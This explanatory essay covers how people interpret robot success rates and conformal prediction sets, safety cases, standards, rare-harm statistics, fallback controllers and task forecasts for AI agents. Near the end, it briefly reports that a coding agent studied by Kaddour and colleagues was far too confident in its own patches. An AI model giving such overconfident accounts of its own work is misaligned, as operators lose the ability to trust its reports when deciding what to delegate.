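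In a related experiment by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 people approved or cancelled deliveries by a simulated vehicle that had to evade a pursuer. People who saw ratings of both the likely outcome and the quality of the vehicle's planner completed more deliveries than those who saw one rating or none. They also reported slightly more trust. In *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed also found that performance and trust both increased in an online navigation task.

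### What people do with a success rate

Robot developers more often report a success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how people without robotics training interpret this rate. They showed 101 online participants 16 household tasks for real robot arms, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. Each task came with a different combination of four pieces of information: an estimated success rate for the task, the measured rate for a similar task, a likely failure, and a past failure on the similar task. Participants then watched a video of a success or a failure, chosen at random with the chance of a success equal to the robot's real success rate.

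People felt more comfortable with the robot when the rates were high. Only the estimate for the task itself made their predictions significantly more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. That is a poor result, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right more often. (The comparison is a little harsh. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from a five-point scale of confidence in success and counted "neutral" as predicting failure.)

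When participants were most confident of success, the average estimate was only about 76%, so roughly one attempt in four would fail. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a sign that people's confidence may not match the numbers.

Participants wanted to know more than the success rate. Most found descriptions of failures useful, and several asked how bad a failure would be. One of 14 people who watched in person as a robot shelved soup cans worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. In a success rate, a can left on the table and a can dropped on someone's foot both count as the same failure.

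### When the person is worse than the robot

An operator deciding whether to take over needs two forecasts, one for the robot and one for themselves. If the robot has a 70% chance of finishing safely and the operator has a 60% chance, taking over reduces the chance of finishing safely, even if 70% seems low.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in their own judgement.

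However, operators' confidence is a poor guide to their ability. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied 27 people supervising an exploring robot, 19 of whom rated their confidence in intervening. Novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and people with intermediate experience 4.2. Yet novices intervened less successfully than more experienced operators, and in some scenarios the robot did better when left alone. An autonomy contract that hands control to a novice at every alarm could therefore increase failures.

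### Do prediction sets help people choose?

The best evidence on conformal prediction and human decisions comes from classification, where the forecast is a set of possible labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people in its main experiment. Each person named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. They received either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of set had about the same coverage.

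The table gives the improvement in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

| Task | Conformal sets compared with no help | Conformal sets compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Speed did not improve consistently. People did best when the set contained a single label, which indicates fairly high model confidence.

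The model alone sometimes made better decisions than people who were given conformal prediction sets. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, while people with the sets were right 59% of the time. The model alone also did better in the name task.

Small prediction sets may matter as much as correct coverage. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labelled images from 1,000 categories, so a set could contain dozens of labels. People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top guesses on ordinary images, but more accurate with the sets on images degraded by blur, snow or frost.

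The degraded images break the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires. The prediction sets still contained the right label for 38 of the 40 degraded images in the study, while the model's ten most likely labels contained it for only 28. The benefit may therefore depend on how high coverage happened to be for those 40 images. Zhang and colleagues saw coverage of roughly 80% across other selections of degraded images.

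Calibrating each group separately, a remedy for uneven coverage, can make the help itself less even. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 people who classified photographs, short biographies and voice recordings. The table gives the odds of a correct answer with a prediction set, divided by the odds without help, for two of the four age groups in the photographs and for both sexes in the other tasks:

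| Task and group | Pooled calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Calibrating separately for each group made coverage more even across groups but widened the gap in how much the prediction sets helped people. It enlarged the sets for groups where the model was less accurate, and larger sets help people less. Some individual figures are uncertain, including the apparent harm for photographs of older people, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks.

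This argument against separate calibration is weaker for robots. A participant had to pick one label, so a long list was little help. The owner of the breakfast robot can respond to a wide interval for an icy morning by leaving the robot at home. If the interval were narrow but wrong half the time on ice, the owner would see no reason to do so.

### Reading an average as a promise about today

All these benefits depend on people knowing what the stated percentage means. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that even published applications sometimes describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, although the guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets. They compare this to the common mistake, made even by researchers, of thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has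 a 95% chance of containing the true value.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether the usual guarantee is clinically relevant, because an unlucky calibration set can cause poor coverage for every later patient. A calibration-conditional guarantee limits that risk but is still an average over patients.

The misreading is most dangerous when the user knows about a condition that the average doesn't reflect, such as ice on the paths that day. A display could show the measured coverage for similar mornings and the number of trips it is based on. "Right on 11 of 21 icy mornings" is harder to misunderstand than a general 90%, and it shows how little data there is.

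Even a user who understands the guarantee may not know how to act on the interval. Hullman and colleagues note that a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its members are more likely. Suppose the owner has 40 minutes and the interval is 20 to 45 minutes. A cautious owner assumes 45 and keeps the robot at home, while one who looks at the midpoint expects 32.5 and sends it. When there is a fixed deadline, a display should therefore give the probability of meeting it.

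### One fragment of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the university wants one before it allows the robot on campus. One fragment could look like this:

- **Claim:** The robot comes within half a metre of a person on at most 2% of the trips it makes.
- **Evidence:** Before each trip, software calculates a lower bound on the smallest distance to a person. The engineer calibrated this bound on 500 supervised trips for a miss rate of 1%, with 95% confidence. The robot sets off only if the bound is above half a metre, which is true of at least half the planned trips.
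- **Argument:** If the robot sets off and then comes too close, the actual distance was below the bound. This happens on at most 1% of planned trips. Since the robot makes at least half of them, at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of the trips it makes can go wrong in this way.

With 500 calibration trips, the Beta distribution requires using the second-largest score. The 1% applies to all planned trips, so the calibration trips must include ones that the robot would normally refuse, which is one reason to supervise the calibration trips.

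An engineer could support this claim more easily without the interval, by fixing the rule for setting off, making 149 further trips under it and counting the close passes. If there were none, that alone would support the 2% limit with 95% confidence, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. The interval adds a way to decide which trips to refuse. Recording distances also reveals a shrinking margin before anyone gets hurt. For example, the typical smallest distance could fall from 1.5 metres in October to 0.7 in December while the count of close passes stayed at zero.

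Four assumptions need evidence of their own:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New trips resemble the calibration trips | Trips at all hours, in all seasons and on all routes; regular checks of new errors | Term starts and the paths become twice as crowded |
| The policy is the same | Records of software and hardware versions; new calibration after each update | An update makes the robot faster |
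| Distance captures the harm | An analysis of possible accidents; incident reports | A cyclist swerves to avoid the robot and falls 2 metres away |
| The fallback works in time | Braking tests at full speed and load on every surface | The robot slides on ice |

The last row follows from the robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres to stop. If ice reduces its deceleration to 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.7 metres. An alarm at 2 metres would prevent a collision on dry ground but not on ice, even if the forecast behind it were perfectly calibrated.

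The first assumption can also fail in the middle of a trip. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, propose a check for this. At each step, their software uses the robot's model to calculate the probability of an observation at least as unusual as the one just made. For a normally distributed prediction, this probability is about 0.05 when the observation is two standard deviations from the mean. If the probability falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task again and updates the operator's forecast.

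The check was tested in simulated and real navigation and demonstrated with a human operator, but no controlled trial was run to see whether it improves decisions. The threshold has to allow for repeated checking. With a threshold of 0.05 and three independent measurements per step, even a correct model would trigger an update at about 14% of steps. The new forecast also comes from the same model whose last forecast failed the check, so it may be wrong for the same reason.

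If the owner makes the final decision, the safety case needs a fifth assumption, that people respond correctly to what they see. Participants in Conlon and colleagues' study also followed random ratings, so evidence of good calibration doesn't replace a test with users.

### What the standards ask for

The main standards and guidance documents call for much more than a statistical guarantee. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case and monitoring after release to check that its claims remain true. The interval could supply one of the monitored numbers, for example the share of trips that fall short of their predicted distance.

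ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. Developers following it search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including conditions they do not yet know about. An interval calibrated on ordinary trips helps little with that search. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety requirements for road vehicles to their AI components, including the data used to develop them.

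The University of York has published two guides that help developers build the safety argument. AMLAS covers a single machine-learned component, from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. In the campus example, the accuracy of the distance forecast belongs in an AMLAS argument, and the braking distance on ice belongs in a SACE argument.

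The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for what conformal prediction provides. In its guidance on machine learning, the agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to give quantified bounds on how well a model will perform on new data. A coverage guarantee is such a bound, provided the new data come from the same conditions.

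These documents leave most choices of statistical method to the developer. A developer who cites a conformal guarantee must still explain why its assumptions hold and why the permitted miss rate is acceptable.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

A limit of 2% is far too lax for serious injury. If the permitted miss rate is one in a million, even the marginal guarantee needs at least 999,999 calibration trips. If each trip takes 25 minutes, one robot would have to drive continuously for more than 47 years to complete them. Calibration-conditional coverage with 95% confidence needs about three million trips.

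The second figure comes from the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The same limit applies to any method that relies only on counting, so conformal prediction neither causes it nor can remove it.

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same rule, a self-driving car must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who published this calculation in 2016, found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a major software update could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

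A small miss rate also doesn't show where the misses lie. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that estimate the region a system can reach by simulating many runs. Such an estimate can contain 99% of the probability and still leave out a thin strip that extends into the road.

They ask how many runs it takes to come within a distance r of every point the system can reach. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to

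(e^(LT) × R/r)^n,

where n is the number of dimensions of the state, T is the duration, R is the size of the starting region and L limits how fast neighbouring runs can drift apart. With six dimensions, halving r takes 64 times as many runs. If L is 0.5 per second, forecasting two seconds further ahead takes about 400 times as many. Liu and colleagues prove that no method using independently sampled runs can avoid this growth in general. Choosing the starting points cleverly reduced the error in their experiments, but larger problems still became rapidly harder.

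### Verification and simulation

Formal verification avoids counting by proving a property of a mathematical model. One form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure. If the system stays out of those states, it is safe as long as the model is right, however rare the dangerous situation is.

The usual calculation divides each dimension of the state into a grid. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions take a million points and six take a trillion. Israelsen and colleagues add that users find it hard to translate their goals into formal logic, and that engineers often have to replace yes-or-no guarantees with probabilities when the environment is random. The proof also doesn't cover icy paths if the model doesn't include ice.

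Simulation can produce rare events on purpose. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in 1% of these cases. If there are no other collisions, the collision rate is one in a million trips, and an engineer would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to see 100 collisions. If the engineer simulates only trips on which a child runs out, about 10,000 trips are enough. The engineer then multiplies the measured 1% by 1/10,000 to get the collision rate for ordinary trips.

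This needs far less computing, but the result now also depends on knowing how often children run out and on the simulated child behaving like a real one. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true collision rate is ten times as high as the estimate. The method also covers only the dangers that the engineer thought of simulating.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback controller is a simpler or more cautious policy that takes over when the main one runs into problems. It can greatly reduce the harm the main policy causes, but only if it takes over while recovery is still possible.

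Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use conformal prediction to decide when to switch from a main controller to a fallback. They train the fallback together with a function V that estimates the safety margin the fallback could achieve from a given state. Since V may overestimate this margin, they compare V with the margin the fallback achieves in calibration runs and calculate a correction q from the overestimates. Before each step, the software predicts the next state under the main controller, which keeps control only if V − q is positive in that state.

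For example, if q is 0.5 metres and V is 0.8 metres in the predicted next state, the corrected margin is 0.3 metres and the robot continues as planned. If V is 0.4 metres, the corrected margin is −0.1 metres and the fallback takes over.

The corrected rule switches earlier than the rule that produced the calibration data, so the system visits different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may break exchangeability. They therefore add a second stage, where they record new runs of the complete system with its final switching rule and calibrate on the smallest margin in each run. The second stage gives stronger evidence for a safety case because its data come from the system that will operate and it covers whole runs. By the usual counting argument, 299 such runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe.

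The second stage matters more when several fallback controllers are available. In one version, Tabbara and colleagues train several independently, and the main controller keeps control if at least one of them has a positive corrected margin, so the decision depends on the highest estimate. If there are five controllers and each one's estimate is too high in up to 5% of cases, the highest estimate could be too high in up to 25%.

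A fallback also makes the arithmetic of rare harm more manageable, because engineers can test each part separately. Suppose the main policy gets into danger on 1% of trips, the monitor misses 5% of these, and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases it takes over. Harm then occurs on a share of

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0006

of trips, or six in 10,000. Showing directly that the rate is no higher than this would take about 5,000 trips without harm. Testing the parts would take 299 ordinary trips without danger, 59 dangerous situations that the monitor catches and 299 in which the fallback succeeds, each for 95% confidence in one part. Engineers can stage the dangerous situations on a test track.

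The second and third percentages must be measured in dangerous situations like those the robot will meet. Fog that blinds the main policy may also blind the monitor, so a monitor that misses 5% of dangers in clear weather could miss nearly all of them in fog.

### Forecasts for software agents

Operators face the same decision about what to delegate to AI agents that write code or do research. Benchmarks for these agents usually report the share of tasks completed, and this average can hide large differences between kinds of task. If an agent completes 80% of small bug fixes and 20% of large rewrites, and receives equal numbers of both, its average of 50% is far from its success rate on either kind.

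The 20% figure is more useful than the overall figure to a user who needs a large rewrite, just as the coverage on icy mornings is more useful to the robot's owner. But the user can't tell an easy rewrite from a hard one using either figure. Asking the agent whether it will succeed is not enough, since the coding agent that Kaddour and colleagues studied was far too confident in its own patches.

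A developer with a log of thousands of finished tasks could calibrate a forecast for each new task, using features such as the task's type, its length and the age of the code. The log would go out of date whenever the developer replaced the underlying model. If the new model were much better, a forecast calibrated on the old model would be too pessimistic.
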